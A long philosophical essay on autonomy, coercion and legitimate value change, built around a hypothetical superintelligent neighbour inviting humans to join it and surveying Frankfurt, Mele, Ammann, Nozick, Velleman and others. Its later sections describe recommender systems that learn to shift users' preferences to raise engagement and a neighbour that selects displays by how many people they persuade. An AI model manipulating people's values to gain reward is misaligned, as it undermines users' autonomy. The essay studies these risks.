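Christman's approach therefore faces a regress of its own. The standards Mara uses to review her history have a history too. If the visit made her more tolerant of clever hosts, we need to review that tolerance, and it isn't clear which standards we should use. According to *Autonomy, Regress, and Manipulation*, Sarah Buss and Peter Railton take the regress to show that autonomy doesn't consist in deliberation or endorsement. But the paper defends a theory based on deliberation, which it grounds in a person's nature as a rationally reflective being.

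We could instead ask Mara to judge the process in the spring, before the visit has changed her. We would ask only about the method, because if she knew where the visit leads she would reject it, and she could veto every change she didn't already want. She might well agree to let a month of sightseeing and truthful conversation change her mind, whatever she ended up wanting, because she acquired many of her present opinions in much the same way. Nell would have said no if we had asked her the night before whether someone could operate on her brain while she slept. This test distinguishes the twins without giving the earlier self control over the result. It doesn't end the regress, because Mara's spring opinions about methods have a history too. It also assumes that she knows roughly what a month of conversation can do to her.

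### Bypassing a person's judgement

Alfred Mele's account focuses on a person's capacities for controlling her own mental life, including the capacities to assess and revise her values rationally and to identify with values after informed reflection. As Weimer explains, Mele holds that a desire can fail to be authentic if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed these capacities and, as a result, she is now *practically unable to shed it*. That is, she can't bring about the conditions that would let her get rid of the desire, and those conditions won't arise otherwise.

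Nell's wish to join clearly bypassed her capacities, and if she also can't shed it, it isn't authentic. Mara's month was more mixed. She used her judgement when she questioned the 130-year-old cellist about her life. But after thirty days without a queue or a broken machine, her own town may have started to look shabby to her without any judgement on her part. If so, it matters whether a year back home would let her shake off that impression.

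Being able to shed a desire can matter even when a person acquired it autonomously. Mele describes Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful reflection to become a heroin addict so that she can study addiction from the inside. Later she concludes that the experiment is too dangerous, but by then she can't get rid of the desire. Although she acquired it autonomously, she isn't autonomous in continuing to have it. This is a counterexample to Christman's original conditions, because a desire that met them when it developed would count as autonomous forever.

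Mele suggested in 1993 that a person autonomously keeps a desire only if she either could shed it or doesn't rationally judge that she should. Weimer points out that Mele left this condition out of his later theory, and argues that a full account needs some condition on keeping a desire as well as on acquiring it. Mele's condition may be too lenient in Mara's case. If life with the neighbour left her unable to shed her wish to be there and unable to see any reason to, she would still meet it.

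It is harder to say what is wrong when someone controls the result without bypassing the person's own capacities. Suppose the neighbour could tell Mara millions of true and relevant things, and knows her well enough to choose twenty that will lead her to want to join. It could instead have chosen twenty that would have led her to stay. Mara thinks carefully about each one and does all the evaluating herself, but the neighbour has determined her conclusion, which is the power Hayek said no producer had.

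Mele's defenders could reply that the neighbour did bypass her capacity for *informed* reflection, because she never learned what the neighbour left out. But nobody ever hears everything relevant, so they would have to explain which omissions matter. They could say that an omission matters if the neighbour left a fact out because it would have changed her mind.

### Three people who come to love jazz

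The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann defends a standard based on how much control a person has while their values are changing. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that human values aren't fixed, that some ways of changing them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to change them. "Legitimate" describes how the change came about. A person can come to have bad values legitimately, just as a government that won a fair election can be legitimate and still govern badly.

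Three of Ammann's characters come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts, until he appreciates jazz as much as the friend who took him. He is an aspirant in Callard's sense. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no particular opinion about jazz until a recommender system, which is software that picks what to show each user, shows Finley a stream of videos about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed with jazz.

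All three end up with much the same love of jazz, so the love itself can't explain why Elsa's case is troubling and Daniel's isn't. Ammann thinks the main difference is how far each person determined the process and could *course-correct*, meaning slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point. The cult deliberately undermined Elsa's ability to stop, even if she chose to attend her first meeting. Finley's case is in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley wasn't looking for anything, the company chose the videos for its own commercial reasons, and compulsive watching makes it harder to stop and think. Ammann offers this as a starting point and accepts that legitimacy may come in degrees.

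Mara is closer to Daniel than to Elsa because she chose the visit and could have gone home any day. But unlike Daniel, she wasn't trying to appreciate anything in particular, so she had less reason to keep track of how she was changing.

Much like Akhlaghi, Ammann holds that preventing legitimate change is also wrong, even if it leaves people's existing values alone. Ammann argues that anyone who wants to be free to develop their own values should want other people to have the same freedom. Ammann also draws on Mill's argument for liberty, that people have often been wrong about what is valuable and so should leave themselves room to change their minds.

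A society can obstruct change without forbidding anything. Ammann borrows the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*. For example, students and teachers care about wisdom and curiosity, but schools measure grades. People then focus on what grades measure, become worse at noticing what grades leave out, and eventually care about it less. Suppose Mara's council publishes a yearly score for housing, health and income, and judges every policy by it. After twenty years, people might see nothing worth having in the music across the border, because it wouldn't raise the score. AI could make this worse. An assistant that suggested hobbies to fit someone's existing tastes would make her less likely to acquire new tastes.

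One of Ammann's readers objected that cults are very bad at keeping their members, and that people take on the values of a new social group all the time without anyone minding. The reader also considered a simpler rule, that a change is illegitimate if it is caused by something that acts directly on the brain. This rule covers heroin and an iron rod through the brain, but it also covers antidepressants, which can change what people value and which many patients are right to take. An exception for consent doesn't completely fix the rule, because a patient might agree to take a drug that cures most people and be one of the few it makes psychotic.

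Ammann's standard handles these cases fairly well. The ordinary patient chooses the drug and can stop taking it if she dislikes what it does. The unlucky patient loses the ability to course-correct, which is a large part of what has gone wrong.

The same reader next gives a harder example, in which someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more like a mass murderer, and he can take as many as he likes on the same terms. Suppose he would need at least $900,000 to accept the first pill, and each pill makes him mind the next one less. He will take the first, and then he will take all hundred. He could course-correct by stopping after any pill, but he loses the desire to.

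Mara has a milder version of this problem. She can leave at any time, but from day 12 she no longer prefers home. The reader suggested that Gandhi could sign an agreement restricting his future self, which leads to the same trouble that Parfit's young Russian had with his older self. A less drastic precaution would be for every visitor to go home for a week after day 10 and then decide whether to return. On day 10, Mara still scores staying at 5 and joining at about 4.3. She could return, but she would have to choose to while her old preferences still had some influence.

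Another reader thought Ammann's standard was too strict. Some worthwhile changes may be dangerous to stop halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge. If Mara would approve of such a change now, and a wiser Mara would approve of it too, it seems acceptable even though she can't interrupt it. Ammann took this objection seriously but was wary of relying on a wiser self's approval, because nobody knows what that self would approve of and there may be more than one such self. Ammann accepted that the standard would sometimes rule out good changes, such as pressing a button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful.

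A third reader denied that anyone should want her most basic values to change. On this view, a change is legitimate only when a person has found better means to what she always cared about. That fits the case where Mara gives up blight research because the neighbour has found a cure, but not the case where she comes to care half as much about her parents. This reader would presumably say that in the second case she has lost something. But the reader also conceded that real people aren't coherent enough to have a fixed set of basic values, which makes it unclear what Mara should be protecting.

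### Conversation, competition and persuasion

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, worries that competition will distort how people work out what they want. He contrasts it with deliberation, in which people think, learn from each other and try to settle their disagreements. Competition, which includes making money, running advertisements and fighting wars, pushes people towards ideas that spread easily or help them win, whether or not they would accept those ideas on reflection. Christiano would like to separate the two as far as possible. If people had trustworthy AI systems to compete on their behalf, they could take their time deciding what they want.

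Persuasion is hard to separate in this way because it can belong to both. Mara needs to talk to the neighbour's citizens to learn how they live, but any who want recruits have a reason to be selective about what they tell her. Her own council has a reason to be selective in the other direction. Christiano suggests that groups could deliberate separately for a long time, or agree not to manipulate each other, but he expects the results to be messy. People who deliberate separately also can't learn from each other.

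Christiano also thinks competition has some value as a check on bad thinking. Wei Dai, who has discussed these problems with him for years, asked whether human deliberation got as far as it did only because of competition. Dai guessed that bad deliberation could easily waste more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. Neither guess has much data behind it. If competition does expose mistakes, closing the border would protect people in the human domain from persuasion but also make their mistakes more likely to persist.

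*New circumstances, new values?* raises a problem for judging methods of persuasion in advance. It points out that hardly anyone objects to a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone who disagrees with them, but most people object to brainwashing. No human can currently rewrite most people's goals in ten minutes of talk, but an AI might be able to, and then the conversation would also be brainwashing. When Mara says in spring that she would let a month of conversation change her mind, she is thinking of conversations with people.

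One commenter replied that nobody's values differ between the two cases. People have always wanted to keep control of their own minds, and they would avoid a conversation they expected to take it away. This reply is right if Mara knows the conversation will make her obedient. It is weaker if the conversation would give her good reasons and also change nearly everything she cares about. She has never had to decide whether that would be persuasion or brainwashing, so her existing views may not contain an answer.

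Another comment in the same discussion says that finding a person's true preferences involves more than learning. An earlier commenter had given the example of people who encounter a religious or political movement and become devoted to a single overriding goal. The movement may have given them a new desire, though they may think they have discovered what they always wanted.

Perhaps the month formed Mara's preference more than it changed one, as Kanwal and Tran's evidence suggested. That wouldn't excuse the neighbour if it steered her. If she had no settled preference, the neighbour can't claim it only helped her see what she already wanted.

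### Four routes to the same desire

We can compare these accounts by imagining four ways Mara could have acquired the same wish to join. In each case she ends up endorsing it.

- **A chance sighting.** She is out walking near the border, sees a festival on the other side and can't stop thinking about it.
- **A chosen visit.** She asks to spend a month with the neighbour, and her hosts answer her questions honestly and leave her time to think.
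- **A tuned display.** A screen in her town shows her scenes from the neighbour's life, and chooses each one by predicting what will most increase her wish to join.
- **Direct alteration.** Somebody changes her brain while she sleeps, as happened to Nell.

| Account | Chance sighting | Chosen visit | Tuned display | Direct alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Hers | Hers | Hers | Hers |
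| Dworkin | Hers, if she reflects on it freely | Hers | Doubtful, if the display also steers her reflection | Not hers, if the alteration produced her endorsement |
| Christman (revised) | Hers | Hers, unless an honest record of the month alienates her from it | Depends on how she reacts when she learns about the tuning | Probably not hers, unless the alteration also stops her minding |
| Mele | Probably hers | Hers, as far as she used her own judgement | Not hers, if the display bypasses her judgement and leaves her stuck with the want | Not hers, if she is unable to shed it |
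| Ammann | Mostly legitimate, since what she does next is up to her | Legitimate, while she is able to change course | Partly legitimate, like Finley's love of jazz | Illegitimate |

What the accounts imply is least certain for the tuned display, and a real visit could turn into one. If the hosts adjusted the guides, the weather and the conversation each day according to what had moved Mara most the day before, her month would belong in the third column even though she asked for it. She might never notice the tuning, so the neighbour would have to tell her about it or let someone she trusts inspect how it plans its visits.

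## When showing or offering something counts as interference

Whether a want is a person's own and whether somebody interfered with her are separate questions. Suppose a fever leaves Petra, who lives near the border, with an overwhelming longing for the neighbour's music. She wishes the longing would go away, so on Frankfurt's account it isn't her own. But nobody has interfered with her, because an illness caused the longing.

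In the opposite case, Ivo has wanted to join the neighbour since he was twelve and has spent years preparing. A month before he leaves, his brother writes him three letters begging him to stay, and the neighbour's border office intercepts them. Ivo would have gone even if he had read them, and his desire to go is as much his own as anyone's. But the office interfered with his decision by hiding letters he was entitled to read.

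So neither the neighbour nor Mara's council can settle whether the neighbour interfered just by showing whether the people who join really want to. We also have to look at what the neighbour did.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published an analysis of coercion that shaped most later work on the subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick holds roughly that one person coerces another by announcing a consequence that would make some action worse for her than not doing it. She must also believe the announcement and avoid the action partly because of it. If the neighbour told Mara it would flood her valley unless she joined, and she joined to save the valley, it would have coerced her.

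An offer can have the same form as a threat. "Your money or your life" is robbery when a mugger says it, but a drug company could say much the same thing when offering to sell someone a life-saving drug. Nozick tells the two apart by asking whether refusing would leave the person worse off than a baseline. The baseline here is the normal or expected course of events, not the course her preferences would have taken. Refusing a robber leaves her worse off than she would normally be, while refusing a travel agent only means she doesn't get a holiday.

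*Coercive Offers* sets out a more exact version, which Steiner proposed in 1975. Let *a* be how good things are for a person if she does what the proposer wants, *b* how good they are if she doesn't, and *n* how good they would have been if nobody had proposed anything. Then

offer: a > b = n

threat: n > a > b

throffer (a mixture of the two): a > n > b

In the spring Mara scores staying at 6 and joining at 2. Suppose the neighbour threatens her water supply, so that staying would be worth only 1. Then n is 6, a is 2 and b is 1, which is a threat. If the neighbour invites her instead, a is 2 while b and n are both 6. Steiner's formula doesn't count this as an offer, because Mara doesn't want to accept. *Coercive Offers* points out that this is a mistake, since an offer can be unattractive. The important part of the formula is b = n, which means that a person who turns down an offer is exactly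 where she would have been without it. This is why most philosophers think offers leave freedom intact.

The baseline is often hard to identify, though. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip one day's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating him. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers. Alan Wertheimer used a moral baseline throughout, so he counted a proposal as a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than she ought to be.

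This matters because people in the human domain need so much of what the neighbour has. Suppose the neighbour can easily cure the crop blight and offers to do so for Mara's town if fifty people join. The town has never had the cure, so by the ordinary baseline this is an offer. But if a rich civilization owes help that it can easily give to neighbours whose harvests are failing, then the town is worse off without the cure than it ought to be, and the neighbour is making a threat. People who disagree about what the neighbour owes will therefore disagree about whether it is coercing anyone, even if they agree on the facts.

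The case is clearer if the neighbour caused the need. David Zimmerman imagined an employer who makes sure that nobody on an island can build a boat, then offers a starving man there a job at miserable pay. Zimmerman called the offer coercive because he thought it should be compared with how the man would have fared without this obstruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that stopping the boats is the coercive act, and that the offer merely exploits it. Either way, if the neighbour had hired away every scientist who might have cured the blight, it could not defend inviting people by pointing out how much worse off they would be without the invitation.

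### Offers that people can't resist

Frankfurt thought an offer could coerce someone even if refusing it would leave him no worse off. A course handout, *Coercion* (2026), gives his example of a man who would rather be famous than obscure but doesn't want this preference to move him. He fights it, fails, and accepts an offer that will make him famous. Frankfurt says the offer coerced him because it worked through a desire he could not resist and did not want to act on. Someone with a pathological terror of bees is in a similar position if another person threatens him with a sting. He may think it more reasonable to accept the sting and still be unable to do so.

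On this view, the neighbour could treat two visitors the same way and coerce only one of them. Its invitation doesn't coerce Mara, who is happy to have the desires she has in the autumn, but it would coerce a visitor who hated her longing to join and gave in to it.

Few philosophers have followed Frankfurt in holding that a person is coerced only if their will is overpowered. Many people also doubt that temptation excuses anyone. If a man hurts somebody because a rich stranger offered him a fortune to do it, we don't usually say that he had no choice.

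Medical researchers face a practical version of this problem when they pay people to take part in trials. In *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026) separate three worries, all called "undue inducement". Large payments might make people misjudge the risks, lead them to hide a medical condition that should exclude them, or sway people who don't want to take part but can't turn the money down. Al and colleagues think the first two worries are manageable or have little evidence behind them. They take the third more seriously, giving the example of someone who distrusts the researchers but finds the payment too hard to refuse. Her consent is defective even if the trial is perfectly safe.

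To decide when this has happened, Al and colleagues use Christman's test of whether she would feel alienated from her decision. They suggest measuring alienation indirectly, by checking whether more people regret taking part or drop out when the payment is larger. Until there is better evidence, they would limit incentives to about 100 euros, on top of expenses and compensation for people's time.

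The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel thinks these worries are overblown. If an ethics committee has ruled out unreasonable risks, he sees nothing wrong with paying people to do what they otherwise wouldn't, since nearly all jobs do this. Al and colleagues reply that trials intervene in people's bodies and so require a higher standard of consent. Joining the neighbour would presumably require a standard at least as high, since it may change a person's body and nearly everything else in her life.

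The neighbour could publish how many people regret joining and how many return home. It would be a bad sign if people who joined after a lavish offer returned twice as often as people who joined without one. Low figures would be less reassuring than in a drug trial, however, because people whose values have changed may not regret joining even if they joined against their will.

*An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making* (Ambuehl, 2024) examines whether large offers distort judgement. Ambuehl offered American students either $3 or $30 to eat insects such as mealworms and mole crickets. Before deciding, some could watch a video in favour of eating insects or a video against it. The favourable video was chosen by 81% of students at $3 and 89% at $30, so the larger payment did make students more likely to look for encouragement. After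 they had decided, Ambuehl had them view, touch and smell the insects and then state the lowest payment they would now accept. By this measure, about a fifth of the choices at $3 were mistakes, compared with just under a tenth at $30.

In a second experiment, people chose whether to risk losing €100, and could first consult either a bold adviser or a cautious one. Larger payments again led more people to choose the bold adviser. People also became too optimistic, putting the chance of success at about 57% on average when it should have been 50%. But mistakes became only slightly more common. Ambuehl found no way to weigh the losers against the winners that would justify allowing the transaction at a low payment and forbidding it at a high one. He also showed that perfectly rational people would seek encouragement when the payment is high, because they then lose more by wrongly refusing.

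This is good evidence that one-sided curiosity doesn't prove harm. If Mara reads mostly cheerful accounts of the neighbour after it invites her, she may be behaving sensibly. But the experiments measured welfare, and Ambuehl says that autonomy and consent need separate study. The experiments also judged welfare by the preferences people had after inspecting the insects. Ambuehl worried that the payment or the videos might have altered those preferences, so he repeated the analysis using the preferences of students who had seen no video and been offered only $3. In that analysis, higher payments increased losses as well as gains, though still not in a way that supported a cap on payments. The equivalent for Mara would be to judge her choice by the preferences of similar people who never crossed the border. By those preferences, joining might look like a very large mistake.

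### What an invitation costs the people who decline it

Offers are supposed to be harmless because they only add an option, but Gerald Dworkin's 1982 paper "Is More Choice Better than Less?" argued that this often isn't true. It built on the work of Thomas Schelling, who had shown that having fewer options can help in a negotiation. If a union leader's members would never approve a pay cut, he can hold out against one, but once they authorise him to offer it, management may settle for nothing less. Dworkin added the example of a night cashier in a shop, who is safer if he can't open the safe. If he could open it, robbers would have a reason to point a gun at him, and he would be right to obey them while wishing he had never been able to open it.

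Some choices are also a burden in themselves. In the class notes *Dworkin on Choice*, Green discusses Dworkin's case of prospective parents who learn from a test that their child would have Down's syndrome. Because of such tests, parents now have to decide about something that used to just happen to them, and the decision can be terrifying. Green's students added that the parents may face social pressure in both directions, and that others may feel less responsible for helping a family that chose its situation.

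David Velleman developed the idea in *Against the Right to Die* (1992). He thought that some patients ought to have help in dying, but he opposed a general right to it. His main argument was that even if every patient chose what was best for him, having the option would harm some of them by removing the possibility of staying alive by default. Normally nobody has to explain why he is still alive. Once a patient has refused a doctor's offer of death, his survival looks like his own choice, and other people can ask him to justify it. His family may never mention the cost of his care, but he can guess what they are thinking. He may reasonably decide to die because he can't bear to live as someone who refused the offer.

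Velleman gives the example of a dinner invitation. Before I invite you, you are absent from my table without having chosen to be. Once I invite you, you can accept or refuse, but you can no longer be absent by default. Asking first whether you would like an invitation doesn't help, because the question puts you in much the same position.

The people who stay in the human domain are in this position once the neighbour invites them. Take Tomas, a baker in Mara's town, whose preferences never change. He scores staying at 6 if nobody expects him to do anything else, and joining at 5. After the invitation, his customers ask why he still gets up at three in the morning, and his daughter asks why he wants to die at 80. Staying is now worth only 4 to him, so he joins. Joining is now his best option, and he would honestly say so, but by his own scores he is worse off than if he had never been invited.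 Although nobody threatened him, his scores fit the pattern of a threat in Steiner's terms, with a at 5, b at 4 and n at 6.

The burden may also spread as people leave. Imagine a hamlet of twenty people who each score staying at 6 if everyone else stays. Each departure makes staying harder to justify and lowers its score by 0.1 for those who remain. The person keenest to join scores joining at 6.05, the next at 5.95, and so on down to 4.15. The first leaves because 6.05 is more than 6. Staying is now worth 5.9 to the others, so the second leaves too, and this continues until the hamlet is empty. Only one of the twenty wanted to leave at the start, and the other nineteen end up worse off than they were.

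Real people's scores wouldn't line up so neatly, and in most places the process would stop somewhere. Staying may even become easier to justify if the people who stay take pride in it. But there is some evidence for the kind of social cost Velleman describes. The Kellogg School of Management (2011) reports research, co-authored by Nicole Stephens, which found that thinking about choice makes people less empathetic and less likely to support certain public policies. If Tomas stayed and then fell ill with something the neighbour can cure, his fellow citizens might be less willing to pay for his treatment because he could have left.

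The comparison with Velleman's patient is weaker for people like Mara. The patient depends on others to stay alive, in a culture that Velleman thinks has little respect for dependence. Mara earns her own living, and if most of the town has stayed, few people will ask her why she did. *'Alive by default'* (2019), a critical discussion of Velleman's argument, describes the burden as having to justify oneself to epistemic peers, people about as well placed to judge as oneself. The neighbour's opinion of Mara may therefore matter less than her sister's. Tomas would feel the burden more if he needed daily care, and parents might feel it most, since they would have to explain to a child why they had turned down another hundred years on her behalf.

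Schmidt (2025) gives a more general reply in *Do we have too much choice*. He accepts that an extra option can leave someone worse off on a particular occasion, but denies that this is a reason for societies to stop expanding choice. People's values change, so they have reason to keep options open, and they can learn from the choices that others make. He also cites a review of 50 studies of "choice overload" in which the average effect was almost zero. But most of this research is about shopping, and shoppers don't have to defend a bad choice to their children. Schmidt is more convincing when he argues that we should count a person's options over her whole life. By that count, the invitation adds many options if people who join can return home, but if joining is irreversible, anyone who accepts gives up all her options at home.

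Velleman's argument doesn't justify closing the border. He says that if people had a moral right to end their lives, he wouldn't consider arguments of this sort against protecting it. Most people think there is a moral right to leave one's country. But a right to leave isn't a right to receive invitations, so the argument still gives the neighbour a reason not to send them. Velleman thought society should at most allow doctors to offer death, not require them to. Similarly, the neighbour could take in anyone who applied without asking everyone else to consider moving.

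### Temptations beyond human resistance

Velleman assumed that people choose well, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Devil's Offers" considers people who sometimes don't. It discusses a novel by John C. Wright in which superintelligent machines will help a citizen do anything peaceful, even delete his own judgement, and nobody may force a cure on him afterwards. According to the summary in MinibearRex's 2013 rerun of the essay, Yudkowsky worries that a single failure of resolve there can lead to permanent addiction or a bad edit of one's own brain. Avoiding this for a lifetime would take a constant, stern will, which may not be much fun.

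Some arithmetic supports him. If a woman has a 1% chance each year of giving in to some irreversible temptation, her chance of giving in at least once over a hundred years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over two hundred years it is about 87%, so the neighbour's long lives would make the problem worse. There is also little reason to expect humans to have evolved enough resistance. Our appetites evolved where nothing was as rich in sugar as a chocolate bar, and many of us already have trouble resisting chocolate.

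Yudkowsky distinguishes between dangerous powers that people develop themselves and those that someone gives them. If Mara had to study neuroscience for twenty years before she could stimulate her own pleasure centres, she would probably know better by the time she could. A superintelligence that gives her the finished device removes that protection. Selling the device in a market is somewhere in between. He concludes that a benevolent superintelligence might be right not to offer certain choices. He denies that this would make it a tyrant, since nobody feels oppressed by gravity even though it keeps us from floating off into space.

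Anti-paternalists reply that adults are entitled to make their own mistakes. The novel's young hero says that he can't be free to make his own successes without being free to make mistakes too. *Compensation for cures* makes a related point in defending good pay for people who take part in medical studies that deliberately infect them. The bioethicist Christine Grady worried that large payments can distort people's judgement. *Compensation for cures* grants that this may sometimes happen, but doubts that experts are better placed than the participants to tell when it does.

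That doubt has less force against a superintelligence, which might well know better than Mara what she would regret. But if the neighbour decides which temptations people in the human domain can handle, it gains much control over their lives, and whether it should have that control is part of the dispute. Everyone could also agree that anyone who asks for something irreversible has to ask again a month later. If Mara's chance of giving in the second time is also 1%, and the two lapses are independent, her risk falls to 0.01% a year, or about 1% over a century. She could still have anything that she goes on wanting for a month.

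This wouldn't protect Mara from a lasting change. Yudkowsky's typical victim has a moment of weakness and would regret it if he still could, but Mara would ask to join again after a month, and probably after a year.

### Power without threats

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes argued that we miss a great deal of power if we look only for open conflicts. A company can defeat a proposal to limit pollution, but it can also be so intimidating that nobody makes one. Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's study of two steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed air pollution controls in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962, apparently because people there expected U.S. Steel to object, so the company hardly needed to do anything. Lukes thought the deepest kind of power shapes what people want so that they have no complaint to make.

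A civilization that could make people want to join it would have an extraordinary amount of this power. But Lukes's original theory applied only when power worked against people's interests, so it gives no grounds for objecting to the neighbour's influence if Mara really is better off there. We can't know whether she is without settling which life is better. Lukes later accepted that having power over someone can be good for that person. His argument also applies to Mara's council, if the council has taught people not to want anything from across the border.

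The political scientist Joseph Nye used the term "soft power" for the ability to get what one wants by attracting others rather than forcing or paying them. American films and universities gave the United States soft power during the Cold War. The concept fits the neighbour very well, but we can't use it to judge whether the neighbour has done anything wrong. A country can attract people with good hospitals or with good propaganda, and both count as soft power. Lukes complained about this because he wanted to know how the attraction works and whether it leaves people able to think for themselves.

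Pettit's theory of freedom raises a different worry. On his view, one party dominates another if it can interfere with her choices as it pleases and she has no control over whether it does, even if it never interferes. A slave with a kind master may always do as he likes, but only because his master allows it. If the neighbour can take over every screen in the human domain, and only its good nature stops it, then it already dominates Mara, even if it has never shown her anything.

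Critics of Pettit such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that a power which nobody is likely to use takes away very little freedom. It also isn't obvious that humans could ever check a superintelligence's power. If they can't, any superintelligent neighbour would dominate them, whether it was good or bad. However, the neighbour could give up some of its power. For example, it could build its displays so that only people in the human domain can switch them on, or let another civilization enforce a treaty against it. Pettit's theory gives it a reason to do this even if its intentions are good, and Mara would be able to see whether it had given up that power.

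### From being visible to selecting for departures

We can now put the neighbour's conduct in order, from the least active to the most.

1. It exists in view. People can see its lights across the river, and it does nothing about them.
2. It answers when asked. Mara writes to ask how long people live there, and it tells her the truth.
3. It displays its way of life. It puts up a large screen at the border showing ordinary scenes, the same for everyone.
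4. It tailors the display to the viewer. Mara sees crop scientists at work, and Tomas sees people sleeping until nine.
5. It selects displays by how many people leave. It tries out thousands of scenes and keeps those after which the most viewers join.

No step involves a lie or a threat, but the writers discussed above would still disagree about where interference begins. Most of them weren't writing about displays, so the table extends their views to cases they didn't consider.

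| Whose view | Where the problem begins |
|---|---|
| Nozick | Nowhere on the list, since people who refuse are no worse off than the baseline |
| Frankfurt | At whichever step gives someone a desire she can't resist and doesn't want to act on, which is likeliest at steps 4 and 5 |
| Al and colleagues | Where an offer sways people who don't want to accept it, again likeliest at steps 4 and 5 |
| Velleman | Some harm at step 1 if everyone knows the border is open, and more from step 3 if the display works as an invitation |
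| Yudkowsky | At step 3, if the display offers people temptations they couldn't have reached by themselves, or at step 2 if an answer does |
| Lukes | Mainly at steps 4 and 5, if the wants that result are against people's interests |
| Nye | Nowhere in particular, since soft power is present from step 1 and may be harmless |
| Pettit | Domination at step 1 if nothing checks the neighbour, and interference once a display manipulates people |

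Step 1 can do harm without being interference. People who look across the river may become unhappy with what they have, and those who stay may feel they have to explain why. But the neighbour has to exist somewhere, and it doesn't wrong people by living well where they can see it. At step 2, refusing to answer Mara's letter would restrict her self-government more than answering it would. At step 3, the neighbour begins to act on people who haven't asked for anything, though a screen that anyone can walk away from is a fairly mild intrusion.

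Step 4 is hard to judge without knowing what the tailoring is for, since good teachers tailor their lessons too. The neighbour might show Mara the same pictures of crop scientists for either of two reasons. If it shows them because she would want to know what had become of her field, it is helping her to learn. If it shows them because it predicts they will weaken her attachment to home, it is using her interest in her work to influence her.

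Whether the neighbour interfered with Mara depends partly on what it was trying to do, even if the pictures it showed her are the same. Two of Frankfurt's examples, described in the handout *Coercion*, suggest that intent doesn't matter to how free she is. In one, a man at a fork in the road takes the right-hand path because someone on the hillside will start an avalanche if he goes left. In the other, he goes right because he can see that an avalanche will happen naturally. Frankfurt thought the man was equally free in both cases. This is plausible, but only in the first has anybody done something to him. Scott Anderson observes in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* that most recent accounts explain coercion by how the victim's situation changes. Such accounts are useful for deciding how free Mara is, but they aren't enough to decide whether the neighbour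 interfered with her.

Intent also affects what happens when people resist. If Mara is bored by the fixed screen at step 3, she goes home and nothing follows. If she is bored at step 5, the neighbour keeps trying other things until it finds what works on people like her. Her judgement then protects her less, because the neighbour stops showing whatever she is good at resisting.

Showing people a way of life can mislead them even if nobody intends to deceive them. Suppose the neighbour makes one film about a whole year of life there, including a dark winter and a lot of hard work, and 3% of viewers leave home after watching it. Another film shows only the summer festivals, and 6% leave. If the neighbour keeps whichever film leads more people to move, it will drop the winter, though nobody decided to hide it and every scene in the remaining film is true. The winter would probably stay in if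 the neighbour instead kept the film whose viewers most accurately predicted what their first year would be like.

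## How a recommender system can be rewarded for changing what people want

A recommender system is software that chooses what to show people, like the software that picked jazz videos for Finley. A neighbour that keeps whichever film sends more viewers across the border has built a crude one. Netflix uses a recommender system to suggest films, and social media companies use them to choose which posts each person sees. A company can't observe what its users value, so it usually rewards the system for engagement, such as clicks, likes or minutes watched.

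Many recommender systems pick whatever the user is most likely to click on next. Companies train others by *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens the choices that lead to the most reward in the long run. Such a system bases each recommendation on a record of how the user responded to recent ones. A number called the discount factor sets how much tomorrow's engagement counts compared with today's.

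Suppose a viewer clicks on half of the calm news clips in her feed but only 30% of the angry ones. After seeing twenty angry clips, she comes to like them and clicks on 90%. Over the first ten clips, calm ones would get about five clicks and angry ones only three. Over a hundred, calm ones would get 50 and angry ones 78, with 6 from the first twenty and 72 from the rest. The angry clips' total is higher from just after the thirtieth clip. So a system trained to maximize clicks over the next ten clips would show her calm ones and leave her taste alone, while one trained to maximize clicks over the next hundred would show her angry ones and change it. Nobody at the company has to intend this, and the system doesn't need anything resembling a plan to change her.

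Companies have a legitimate reason to look beyond the next click, since chasing clicks can drive users away. But they can't easily train a system directly on whether people keep coming back, because that signal is sparse and arrives late. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) instead uses earlier signals, including negative reactions and "rabbit hole" browsing from one item to the next. Someone who follows a trail of pictures for an hour may have found something she loves, or may just find it hard to stop.

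### Simulated users who became easier to satisfy

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but they will respond differently to an article about national politics, because what a user clicks on depends partly on interests that the system can't observe. The system's recommendations can change those interests, which gives it a way to increase its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a system learns to do this.

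They tested this on simulated users with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each possible action. The algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with its early political recommendations. Later recommendations that matched the users' new opinions then succeeded more reliably.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, ran a simulation and scored the results by other preferences as well as the ones users ended up with. The users all started with similar tastes. Over time their tastes shifted to suit what they expected to see, rather like those of Elster's fox. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, which made them easier to please. A system trained for long-run engagement moved nearly all users towards one such set of tastes, and a short-sighted system did the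 same to a lesser degree.

| Total engagement, scored by | Short-sighted system | Long-run system | Long-run system with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preferences users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The preferences they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
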